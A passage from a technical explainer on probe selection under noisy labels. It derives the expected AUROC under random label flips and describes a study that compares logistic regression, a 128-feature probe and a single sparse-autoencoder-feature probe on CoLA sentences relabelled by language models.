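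Choosing the penalty is harder when the validation labels are also noisy. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided using noisy validation data to choose between types of probe, because they no longer represent the clean test data. Random flips don't change the expected order of the candidates, however. If the classes are balanced and the AUROC on correct labels is A, the expected AUROC on labels with noise rate η is

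0.5 + (1 − 2η)(A − 0.5).

A probe that does better on correct labels therefore also does better, on average, on noisy ones. But at η = 0.4, a true difference of 0.02 shrinks to 0.004, which is easy to miss in a small validation set.

Naturally occurring label errors are harder to handle. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that probes for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, often disagreed with labels that looked wrong. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from 25% of the labels. Earlier human checks had disagreed with only 13%, so the language models were probably wrong in some of these cases.

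They then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority verdicts. Overall, logistic regression, the 128-feature probe and a classifier using a single autoencoder feature were about equally accurate. On the sentences where the majority contradicted the original label, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst. That fits the idea that a more restricted probe reproduces fewer labelling errors. However, this test favours weak probes, because random guessing would get half of these sentences right, while a probe that perfectly reproduced the original labels would get them all wrong.
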